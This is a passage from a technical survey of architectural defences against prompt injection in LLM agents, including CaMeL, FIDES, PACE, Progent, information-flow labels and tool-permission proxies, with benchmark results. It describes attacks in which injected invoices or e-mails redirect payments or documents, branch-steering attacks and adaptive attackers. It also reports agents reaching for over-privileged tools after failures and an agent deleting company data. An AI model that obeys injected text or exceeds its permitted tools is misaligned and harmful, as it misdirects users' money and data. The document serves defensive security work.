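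The money can still go to a thief. If the invoice lists the thief's account number, the quarantined model extracts it correctly and the controller passes it to the payment tool, so the attacker does not need an injection. An injection could also make the quarantined model return the thief's number in place of the one on a genuine invoice. Checking the format would not help in either case, because the thief's account number has a valid format.

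The same weakness affects documents. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses an example from the CaMeL researchers, whose system is a successor to Willison's design and tracks where each value came from. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's e-mail address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one and receive the document. Willison acknowledged that he had not known of this flaw in his design.

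An agent can also store a false value and act on it later. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and keeps its details, including an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed on Monday. The agent may plan the right steps and still pay the attacker, because it uses the stored account number.

A designer can remove part of the problem by having the payment tool look up the account number in the vendor record and take only the invoice number and the amount from the e-mail. A false account number on the invoice then has no effect. The amount may still be wrong, and a supplier that really has changed banks needs a separate, verified way to update its record.

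### Matching the pattern to the application

The right pattern depends largely on who can write the untrusted text. Two of the ten applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through illustrate this.

An assistant that manages a user's e-mail and calendar has the same access as the user, so the user gains nothing by attacking it. The danger comes from outsiders, since anyone can send the user a message or an invitation. Plan-then-execute does little to reduce the assistant's usefulness because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what a message contains. The plan does need some flexibility. If the user wants to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to work out who they are and cannot know in advance how many messages to send.

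Replies to outsiders remain risky because hidden text in an attacker's e-mail could make the assistant search for more confidential information and conceal it in the reply. The dual LLM pattern does not fully solve this, because the quarantined model may draft the reply and can leak any data it receives. The quarantined model could also write a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues.

The other application is a furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot. Its documents are internal and carry little risk, but its requests come from the public. Some customers may try to make it say something embarrassing, and an attacker may trick others into pasting a malicious prompt. Planning before reading the documents would not help much, because the chatbot would base its plan on the untrusted request.

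Beurer-Kellner and colleagues first consider a classifier that rejects any request unrelated to furniture. It makes one decision about the whole prompt, so a customer can get an unrelated question through by adding one about sofas. The stricter action-selector pattern compares the request with a list of approved requests and carries out the closest match if it is similar enough. This blocks legitimate requests that the developers did not anticipate, but the approved ones should all be safe.

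If the retailer also wants a model to summarise or format the result, it can use context minimization, which removes unneeded text from the model's input. The model first turns the customer's request into a database query. The application then deletes the request, so the model receives only the query and its result when it writes the answer. For example, if a customer tries to manipulate a car dealer's chatbot into offering a large discount, the chatbot no longer has the customer's prompt when it writes the quote.

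The customer still influences the query, so the database has to check what that customer may look up. An injection can also survive in anything the model wrote while it could see the prompt. For example, a medical chatbot's summary of the patient's symptoms could carry one. The developer can delete the summary as well, or force it into a structured form with no free text.

### Whether code enforces the plan

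A plan protects an application only if something prevents the model from departing from it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that plan in advance with agents that choose one step at a time. The researchers connected the agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for tasks such as managing cloud infrastructure, databases and personal data. The servers ran in a container that the researchers could reset after an attack.

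The agents had to carry out 100 legitimate requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each. Zhang and colleagues also generated 50 malicious requests, with goals such as stealing data or disrupting infrastructure, and presented them as prompt injections in outside content. They paired each legitimate request with five random malicious ones, giving 500 cases for each model in each mode. Attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases against the step-by-step agents and 79.05% against the planning agents.

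| Model | Step-by-step: attack success | Planning: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning reduced the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse with a plan than without one. This variation makes sense if the plan was only advice, and Zhang and colleagues describe no code that refused tool calls missing from the plan. They write that the agent generates a plan "to guide the whole workflow", and they credit the improvement to models recognising injections and following the plan. They tested the models without any existing defences and mention plan validation as something others could add.

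The 79.05% figure therefore isn't a fair measure of plan-then-execute as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues define it. If code had enforced the plans, an attack could have succeeded only through tools already in the plan. The test shows that trusting a model to follow its own plan is a weak defence. A company that buys a "planning agent" should find out which program rejects an unplanned call.

In Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, a planner writes the complete plan in a small, restricted language before any tool runs. An interpreter then carries out the plan and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. A quarantined model without tools handles untrusted text. If the plan is malformed or a tool fails, SPA stops rather than asking the planner for a revised plan, because the information that prompted the revision might come from an attacker.

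Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo. In the version that relies on the fixed plan without also labelling data, attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs (0.4%), all on the same task in the banking environment. The agent completed 53.0% of the legitimate tasks when there was no attack. Some tasks failed because SPA does not repair mistakes; about a fifth of all runs ended before the interpreter began to carry out the plan.

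The gap between 0.4% and 79.05% does not measure what enforcement achieves. Girrens and Wang used a different benchmark and one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and they compared only versions of SPA, without including an ordinary agent. Their attacks were also static. An adaptive attacker could not change the order of the steps by rewriting an e-mail, because the planner never reads it, but could target the values that go into the steps, such as account numbers. The test provides little evidence of how often this would work.

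*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent still chooses its actions after reading untrusted text, but the system compares them with a reference set of expected actions. A separate planner produces this set from the user's instruction alone, so an attacker cannot influence it through retrieved text. The system also permits an unexpected action if it finds no malicious intent in it. This lets the agent take harmless actions that the planner did not expect, but an attacker can try to make a harmful action look innocent.

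### The objection that agents become too narrow

Many companies want agents because they can handle unforeseen tasks, but these patterns remove much of that ability. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues agree that their patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, but argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security while both the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language model. They think it is more productive to ask which useful agents can resist injection today, and they recommend building agents for specific applications and combining several patterns.

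This approach suits accounts payable, where most requests follow a few known procedures. A company could give the payment tools only to a narrow agent and let a more flexible one do research without access to money. The approach works less well for someone who wants one assistant to handle both research and payments.

The loss of utility may be smaller than early designs suggest. *Twin Agent* (2026) compares several designs that separate privileges and finds that they greatly reduce attack success but often complete far fewer tasks. It reports that its own version brought attack success close to zero and completed slightly more tasks than the unprotected agent, though all these results come from the system's own developers.

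Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case because they cannot know in advance what a web page will show, so a simple list of actions is useless. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the dual LLM pattern to these agents by having the planner write a single plan with branches for situations the agent might encounter. Text on a page cannot add a step to the plan, but an attacker can add a fake button that misleads the model reading the screen and sends the agent down a harmful branch already in the plan. The paper calls this branch steering.

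*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026) tested this attack on 101 tasks in nine domains. It succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against agents that used the plain dual LLM pattern. The benchmark was built around branch steering, so these rates don't apply to ordinary injections. Separating the models lowered the success rate by only about five percentage points because every step the attack needed was already in the plan. The paper proposes limiting in advance which parameters and destinations each branch may use, so that an agent on the wrong branch can do less damage.

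## Labelling data and controlling where it may flow

The dual LLM pattern does not stop a false account number in an e-mail from reaching the payment tool, because nothing checks who supplied the number. Information-flow control adds this check. The system labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, updates the labels as programs and models combine values, and blocks any action that breaks the rules for those labels. The method is much older than language models; Denning published *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* in 1976.

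### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents by giving each value two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written or altered the value. The confidentiality label lists the people and systems that may read the value.

Suppose a program derives a new value from two others, with integrity labels i₁ and i₂ and sets of permitted readers R₁ and R₂. The new value's labels are:

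- **Integrity:** trusted if i₁ and i₂ are both trusted, and untrusted otherwise.
- **Readers:** R₁ ∩ R₂, the readers that appear in both sets.

One untrusted input can corrupt a result, so any result that uses one is untrusted. A result can also reveal any of its inputs, so only people who may read all of them may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

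Any part of a language model's input may influence its answer, so Costa and colleagues give the answer the combined label of everything the model read. If an agent reads one untrusted e-mail, its whole conversation and every action it chooses afterwards become untrusted.

### Checking a payment

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable application to pay an invoice. The application takes the amount from the purchase order in the company's records and the account number from the supplier's e-mail. The company lists its bank as a permitted reader of both values because the bank needs them to make the payment.

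| Item | Origin | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Clerk's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Amount | Company records | Trusted | Clerk, finance director, bank |
| Account number | Supplier's e-mail | Untrusted | Clerk, supplier, bank |
| Complete payment order | All three | Untrusted | Clerk, bank |

The last row follows from the rules. The order is untrusted because the account number is untrusted, and only the clerk and the bank may read the order because only they appear in all three sets of readers.

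Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies. Under the first, an agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to act and all the action's arguments are trusted. Under the second, an agent may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The payment order satisfies the second policy because the bank may read it, but it fails the first because the account number is untrusted, so the policy enforcement point refuses the payment. The second policy would also prevent the application from e-mailing the complete order to the supplier, which is not a permitted reader.

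The check would also reject an honest supplier's e-mail, because it tests only the label. To pay the honest supplier, the application can take the account number from the vendor record. An employee can also confirm the account number by calling the supplier on a telephone number already on file, and the system then marks the account number as trusted. Raising an integrity label in this way is called endorsement, and adding permitted readers is called declassification.

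A policy can also set different requirements for different arguments. For example, it could require a trusted account number for the payment tool but allow an untrusted payment reference, because a false reference does much less harm.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends the dual LLM pattern by having the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For the clerk's invoice, the program might look like this:

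```
email   = find_email(sender="supplier", subject="invoice")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
amount  = purchase_order(1047).amount
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may access it. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities" (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*). They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which are references that authorise their holder to use a file. In the example, `account` inherits the e-mail's untrusted origin. Each tool has a policy, written as a Python function, which the interpreter checks before running the tool. A policy that requires a trusted account number would stop the program at its last line.

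According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, and many of its failures occurred because it treated all untrusted inputs as equally risky. They do not name the model used, and they cite a different paper for CaMeL, so the figure warrants some caution.

Tallam and Miller of SentinelAI also examine the overhead CaMeL would add in an enterprise. They estimate that the quarantined model roughly doubles the number of model calls. They put a GPT-4 call at one to two seconds, so an application that has the quarantined model read ten e-mails in turn could take more than ten seconds. They recommend reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with an ordinary parser where the data has a fixed structure. In their unpublished internal tests, these changes cut token use and waiting time by up to 50%.

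Tallam and Miller criticise CaMeL's security for trusting the user's request and for not checking whether the final answer could mislead the user, weaknesses it shares with the dual LLM pattern. They suggest screening requests and answers, but this would bring back the kind of filter that adaptive attackers often get past.

Side channels reveal information without sending it directly. Suppose a program requests a web page a secret number of times. No request contains the number, but the website's owner can count the requests. Errors and running times can also reveal secrets. A developer can reduce these leaks by capping the number of repetitions, combining many requests into one, and making successes and failures look alike from outside.

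### FIDES

CaMeL writes its program before it sees any untrusted data, whereas Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) lets the agent choose one step at a time and updates the labels as it works. With this approach, a single untrusted e-mail can cause the agent's whole conversation to be labelled untrusted. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them.

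FIDES reduces this loss by selectively hiding information. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's label with the conversation's. It shows the planner any field that would leave the conversation's label unchanged and stores the others as named variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. For example, the planner might see the date of a bank transaction but only a variable name in place of its description.

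Sometimes the planner has to learn something from hidden text before it can choose the next step. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one:

1. The agent fetches the e-mails, and FIDES hides their text.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the e-mails contain a meeting request, and the system restricts the answer to true or false.
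3. The planner looks at the answer.
4. If it is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting's details into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The answer in step 2 is still untrusted, but FIDES can add its type to the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted true-or-false value and reject untrusted free text, which could carry a new injection. The attacker can still cause an unwanted calendar event by writing a false meeting request.

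Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. The last column is the simple average of the four environments.

| Model and agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
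| GPT-4o, ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| o1, ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| o1, ordinary agent, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

FIDES lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the policy checks would otherwise block, and it does better with the stronger model. Even with o1, it completes about 23 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues also report a gap of 6.3 points, but they measured it with the policy checks off.

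In the security test, which used GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES when neither had checks. With checks, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provide the security guarantee, while selective hiding mainly lets the agent complete more tasks.

These zeros were measured only against static attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, which a company facing unknown attackers could not do. They also removed a few cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks, including some that only changed what the agent told the user, such as one that made it recommend a particular hotel.

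The policy for AgentDojo's money-transfer tool also checked only the decision to call the tool and ignored the labels on its arguments, so it would have allowed the payment to the account number in the supplier's e-mail. A company that wants to stop that payment needs the stricter policy, which would probably block more legitimate tasks.

Costa and colleagues do not report FIDES's running overhead. They expect queries to the quarantined model to add delay and token use, and they have not optimised the system for efficiency. Its formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of data but not what an observer could infer from the order of tool calls. Preventing such inferences would essentially require forbidding the agent to make any publicly visible call after it might have read something confidential.

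### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a related design in which a trusted agent handles trusted data and an untrusted agent with fewer privileges handles the rest. The trusted agent sees an identifier in place of untrusted text. Guardrails check for unsafe uses of that text in privileged operations, such as running a command on the user's computer.

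Those guardrails matter when the user's own request gives an outsider control. For instance, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds one on a fake website. The guide does not tell the agent to abandon its task, because following the guide is the task. A system that tracks data can still recognise that the command came from an untrusted page.

Prompt Flow Integrity raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed while resisting attack to 55.67%, from 27.84% for an ordinary step-by-step agent. On the operating-system tasks of AgentBench, another benchmark, the share rose from 2.63% to 67.79%. No attacks succeeded against Prompt Flow Integrity on either benchmark. As with FIDES, these figures come from the system's developers.

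### PACE

CaMeL and FIDES assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but companies increasingly install tools and instructions written by outsiders. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by checking every tool call immediately before it runs, whatever text led the agent to propose it.

PACE first freezes the call so that the agent cannot change its arguments, then runs two checks. The path check searches a graph of recorded data flows for a route by which untrusted or protected data could reach an unsafe effect. It then chooses the least disruptive way to cut that route, which usually means blocking the call. The effect check works out what the call would do and compares this with permissions that ordinary code derived from the user's authenticated request. Model-generated text cannot add to those permissions.

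Li and colleagues proved their guarantees for a strict version of PACE but tested a more permissive one. In the tested version, the effect check can restore a call that the path check has blocked. That version can also repair some calls without rechecking them. The proof that PACE separates untrusted data from unsafe effects therefore does not cover everything the tested version does.

The tests covered eight benchmarks and three models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. With all three models on AgentDojo, it had a lower attack success rate and higher utility than CaMeL, MELON and Progent, which restricts tool calls. The table compares PACE with CaMeL, using the most successful group of attacks in each case.

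| Model | Defence | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | None | 48.0% | 62.6% |
| | CaMeL | 0.3% | 35.1% |
| | PACE | 0.0% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| | CaMeL | 28.1% | 60.0% |
| | PACE | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 100.0% | 73.8% |
| | CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% |
| | PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% |

CaMeL's attack success rates of 28% and 36% are surprising, because its planner never reads the retrieved text that carries AgentDojo's injections. Li and colleagues ran the competing defences themselves, and at least one seems to have been a poor fit for one of the benchmarks. FIDES with the Qwen model completed no tasks on WASP, a test for web agents, and attacks succeeded more than twice as often as with no defence. Another team should repeat the comparison before a company relies on it to choose between these systems.

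A separate experiment switched PACE's components on and off in 198 AgentDojo cases with the Qwen model. The path check, which blocks calls because of where their data came from, reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero on its own, but utility fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check, which compares calls with what the user had authorised, also reduced attack success to zero on its own and kept utility at 64.6%. In this implementation, the effect check therefore gave the same protection with a much smaller loss of utility.

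### The adaptive test of PACE

Li and colleagues also tested PACE against adaptive attacks. They used 30 pairs of user tasks and attack goals from AgentDojo, ten each from the Slack, travel and office environments. The Qwen model wrote new attacks after seeing the agent's tool calls and PACE's decisions, with up to 50 attempts per pair. The attacks succeeded on 21 of the 30 pairs against the undefended agent and on none against PACE. With PACE in place, the attacks still misled the model into proposing the attacker's call 157 times, but the PACE code around the model blocked it each time.

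The test was small, and with no successes in 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from zero to 11.4%. One model of moderate size both wrote the attacks and ran the agent. By comparison, Kurakin and colleagues gave a swarm of stronger agents 320 queries per scenario.

The choice of goals also favoured PACE, because all 30 required actions outside the user's authority. Li and colleagues found that 375 of AgentDojo's 629 pairs require such actions. In the other 254, the authority check would not block the attacker's action, although another of PACE's checks might. These 254 include 84 of the 144 banking pairs, and the adaptive test left out banking. An accounts-payable application has the same difficulty, because the attacker wants it to make a payment, which the clerk has also asked it to do.

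### Relaxing labels safely

Without a way to relax labels, an application gradually loses the ability to act on its own data. Each new source can make a result untrusted or remove a permitted reader, and none can restore trust or add a reader. A report that draws on files from five departments may end up with no permitted readers.

Costa and colleagues describe one remedy, a method that finds which messages affected a model's answer and generates the answer again from those messages alone. If the untrusted e-mail did not affect the original answer, the new one does not inherit the e-mail's label.

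FIDES's restricted answers are another remedy, but their safety depends on the question. Even a true-or-false answer, which holds only one bit of information, can do harm if the question is whether an invoice is genuine and the agent pays whenever the answer is "true". Several answers together can also carry more information, since ten true-or-false answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

Costa and colleagues also mention marking a document as trusted after a classifier finds no prompt injection in it, but they warn that this could weaken the guarantee. If an attacker got a malicious document past the classifier, it would be labelled trusted and the policy checks would accept it.

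Tallam and Miller propose relaxing the rules for less risky actions. Reading open data would need only a basic check of its origin. Moving a file within the user's environment would need confirmation if any argument was untrusted. Payments and outside e-mails would keep the full checks and require multi-factor approval. This seems a sensible way to avoid needless refusals, but they did not test it on CaMeL.

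### Writing the policies

Somebody has to label the data and decide what each tool may do with it. Tallam and Miller expect this to become a serious burden in a company with hundreds of internal services, because rules written as separate Python functions will duplicate and contradict one another. They recommend a central set of reusable rules in a language designed for policies, such as Rego.

Writing policies may take less work than the number of tools suggests, since Costa and colleagues covered 27 AgentDojo tools with three general policies. A real company would have more exceptions, though, and less certain labels. FIDES can label an e-mail as readable only by its sender and recipients, but somebody may have shared the message more widely. In one test, FIDES could not find the right password-reset link because its labels did not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones.

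### False content that breaks no rule

A trusted label describes where a value came from, but the value may still be false. If a thief convinces an employee over the phone to change a supplier's bank details, the vendor record will contain the thief's account number with a trusted label. A payment to that account then passes every check. The unwanted subscription renewal would also pass if the company's own records supplied the vendor and the amount, because it would involve no untrusted data.

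An agent can also make a bad decision without breaking a rule. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts, but FIDES had hidden the descriptions. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description. FIDES allowed this because the agent had read only trusted fields.

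If a policy accepts untrusted text for some purposes, such as summaries, an attacker can still make a summary misleading or empty. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could require trusted text for summaries too, but it would then block any summary of an outsider's e-mail.

### Adoption

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a May 2026 article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. He added that no production-grade implementation of CaMeL existed. Code for FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity is public, but a company would still have to connect it to its own tools, label its data and maintain the policies.

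McKerchar considers these designs promising but advises companies not to wait for them. In the meantime, he recommends controls outside the model, such as isolated credentials and restricted network access.

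## Limiting which tools an agent may call

A limit on tools is one of the easier controls to add outside the model, because a company can put it between an existing agent and its tools without labelling any data. It also covers a gap left by logins since, as OpenAI points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. For example, the payment agent's service account can pay any supplier in the database, even when the clerk has asked the agent to pay only one.

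### Three levels of permission

A company can restrict an agent's tools at three levels:

- **Visibility:** which tools appear in the list that the model receives.
- **Calls:** which tools the policy enforcement point lets the agent run.
- **Arguments:** which values the agent may pass to each tool.

A payment agent that cannot see the tool for changing bank details is unlikely to call it. But injected text may contain the tool's name, so the enforcement point still has to check each call. A correct payment and a fraudulent one use the same tool, so the enforcement point can distinguish them only by their arguments.

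Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable application to pay invoice 1047 from supplier V-203, and the purchase order allows up to €1,200. The payment tool takes a supplier number and looks up the bank account in the vendor record. A policy for this task could have three rules:

```
allow   read_invoice          when invoice == 1047
allow   pay                   when supplier == "V-203" and amount <= 1200
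forbid  change_bank_details   always
```

The enforcement point blocks any call that no rule allows. If the agent calls `pay(supplier="V-203", amount=1150)`, both conditions for `pay` hold, so the payment goes ahead. If a misleading e-mail leads the agent to call `pay(supplier="V-871", amount=1150)`, the supplier does not match, so the enforcement point blocks the call.

The policy would also have stopped the unwanted subscription renewal, because no rule allows a payment to that vendor. It would not stop the agent from paying invoice 1047 twice, because it checks each call separately. The payment service needs its own check for duplicates.

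### Hiding tools from the model

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares listing an agent's permitted tools in the prompt with restricting them through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers. Each agent presents a signed token that states its role. When the agent asks which tools exist, the proxy returns only the tool categories the agent's role permits, so an analytics agent never receives a payment tool. The proxy checks the role again when the agent calls a tool, in case the agent has made up the tool's name or found it in injected text.

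Uppala built a registry of 507 tools and wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. In some tasks, the user claimed authority to override the restrictions. The table shows how often three models chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | All tools visible, no instruction | All tools visible, permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
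| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Uppala's abstract gives a range of 48–68% for models told not to use the forbidden tools, but the results show that these models received no such instruction. Among models that were given the instruction, the range was 4–37%. The rates of zero follow from the design, since a model cannot select a tool that is not on its list.

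Uppala required the models to call a tool every time, which probably raised the first two columns. In another test, Uppala let the models decline to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not fulfil. With the forbidden tools hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, Qwen in 86% and Llama in 29%. In the other 71%, Llama called a permitted tool that could not do the job, so hiding tools does not prevent an agent from misusing the ones it has.

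The proxy typically added about 1.5 milliseconds to a request for the tool list on a single machine, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer. Its main weakness for accounts payable is that it filters tools by category. The payment agent needs the payment tool, so the proxy has to show it, and the company still needs to limit the arguments the agent can pass to that tool.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

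An agent may also choose a more powerful tool than its task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. For example, one tool might read only the user's calendar, while another could search the whole workspace, including e-mail and files.

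In the experiment, calls to the narrow tools were made to fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. In more than 30% of cases, six of the eleven models then used a broad tool within five turns while they still had a narrow one to try. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

When tools failed, even the more careful models turned to broader ones more often. GPT-5.2 began with a broad tool in only 5 cases, but switched to one in 13 cases after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Similarly, a records agent whose vendor lookup keeps timing out might turn to a database administration tool.

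Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop it from using broader tools than it needs. Yang and colleagues tested one such method on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so after a tool had failed. Training that directly targeted unnecessary use of broad tools reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

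A company can withhold the broad tool rather than rely on the model to choose the narrow one. Withholding it is harder in practice than in the simulation, where a narrow tool was always sufficient. If the records agent occasionally needs the administration tool, the enforcement point can require approval for it, so that a timeout does not give the agent more power.

The same limits reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes. In April 2026, an AI agent accidentally deleted data belonging to PocketOS, a software company. An enforcement point that has no rule allowing deletion would block a deletion call, but it protects the data only if the agent has no other way to delete it, such as a general command line.

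### Progent

A company cannot write a new policy by hand for every invoice. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policies and ordinary code to enforce them. Like the rules for invoice 1047, each Progent rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions. Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. By default, it then explains the refusal and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. A rule can instead stop the agent or refer the decision to the user.

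Progent creates and updates a policy as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so an attacker's text in the result cannot influence this decision.
3. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
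4. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds for every possible value, compares the new policy with the old one.
5. A policy that adds no permissions takes effect immediately. One that adds any permission requires approval.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Lowering the limit for invoice 1047 from €1,200 to €1,150 meets this condition. Replacing supplier V-203 with V-871 does not, because the new policy would allow payments that the old one blocked. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if a malicious e-mail misleads the model that writes the policy.

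People can add fixed rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on changing bank details. These override the model's rules, so the model cannot undo the ban. Fixed rules that allow a tool also override the model's rules, so if somebody allows all payments to approved vendors, the limits for an individual invoice no longer apply to those payments.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing utility. The test used GPT-4o, an older model, both to run the agent and to write the policies. Shi and colleagues added fixed rules allowing harmless read-only tools. They excluded two attack goals that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that need no extra privileges.

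The researchers automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver's safeguard therefore blocked nothing in this test, and the whole improvement came from enforcing the policies that the model wrote. The first policy, without later updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. With a person reviewing the policies, the rate was zero, although the researchers assumed that the reviewer would never allow unrestricted payments. Only 6% of the updates asked for more permissions, so reviewing those requests need not take much time.

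Progent also reduced attack success against Claude Sonnet 4, which was already more resistant, from 6.8% to 0.5%. In a system with a coordinator and six specialised agents, one Progent policy covering all of them stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Three kinds of adaptive attack raised the success rate only slightly, but Progent's developers ran those tests themselves.

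A vague request weakens this protection. If the clerk asks the application to pay whatever the latest supplier e-mail says is due, the first policy cannot specify the supplier or the amount. Both must come from the e-mail, so the person who approves the new permission has to notice if either is false.

A company can run Progent as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent. Checking those requires adding a few lines of code to the agent.

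### What a plan leaves out

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) measured how often such limits interfere with legitimate work. A model reads only the user's request and the tool catalogue, then writes a plan listing the tools the task should need, any argument values the request determines, and any calls that must come in a certain order. Ordinary code compares each call with the plan, typically in about six microseconds.

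Shavit applied this audit to recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o and calculated which attacks it would have stopped. The table gives the results for 76 tasks as each check is added.

| Checks | Attack success | Legitimate tasks with at least one flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | Not applicable |
| Tool is in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tool, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

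The full audit cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, a reduction of about 93%. Most of that reduction came from the simple list of tools. Checking the order of calls prevented few further attacks but flagged many more legitimate tasks.

At least 15% of the legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan had omitted. A better enforcement program cannot fix this, because the user's request does not always show which tools the task will need. Progent addresses this by updating its policy during the task, but it must then accept or reject changes prompted by untrusted text.

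Many of the flagged calls only looked something up. Shavit therefore let the agent read the user's own data without an audit, reasoning that an injected lookup does no harm until the agent changes or sends something. With the tool and argument checks in place, this cut the share of legitimate tasks that the audit blocked from 16.2% to 8.8%, without increasing the number of attacks that reached their harmful step. The exemption could not include fetching web pages, because an agent can leak data through the address it requests.

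Recorded runs don't reveal how an agent would respond to a refusal. It might find another way to carry out the attack or to finish the user's task, so the figures may overstate both the audit's protection and the loss of utility. AgentDojo's tool filter, which has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, allowed 6.5% of attacks in complete runs and did not reduce utility. A company could reasonably start with such a filter before adding stricter checks.

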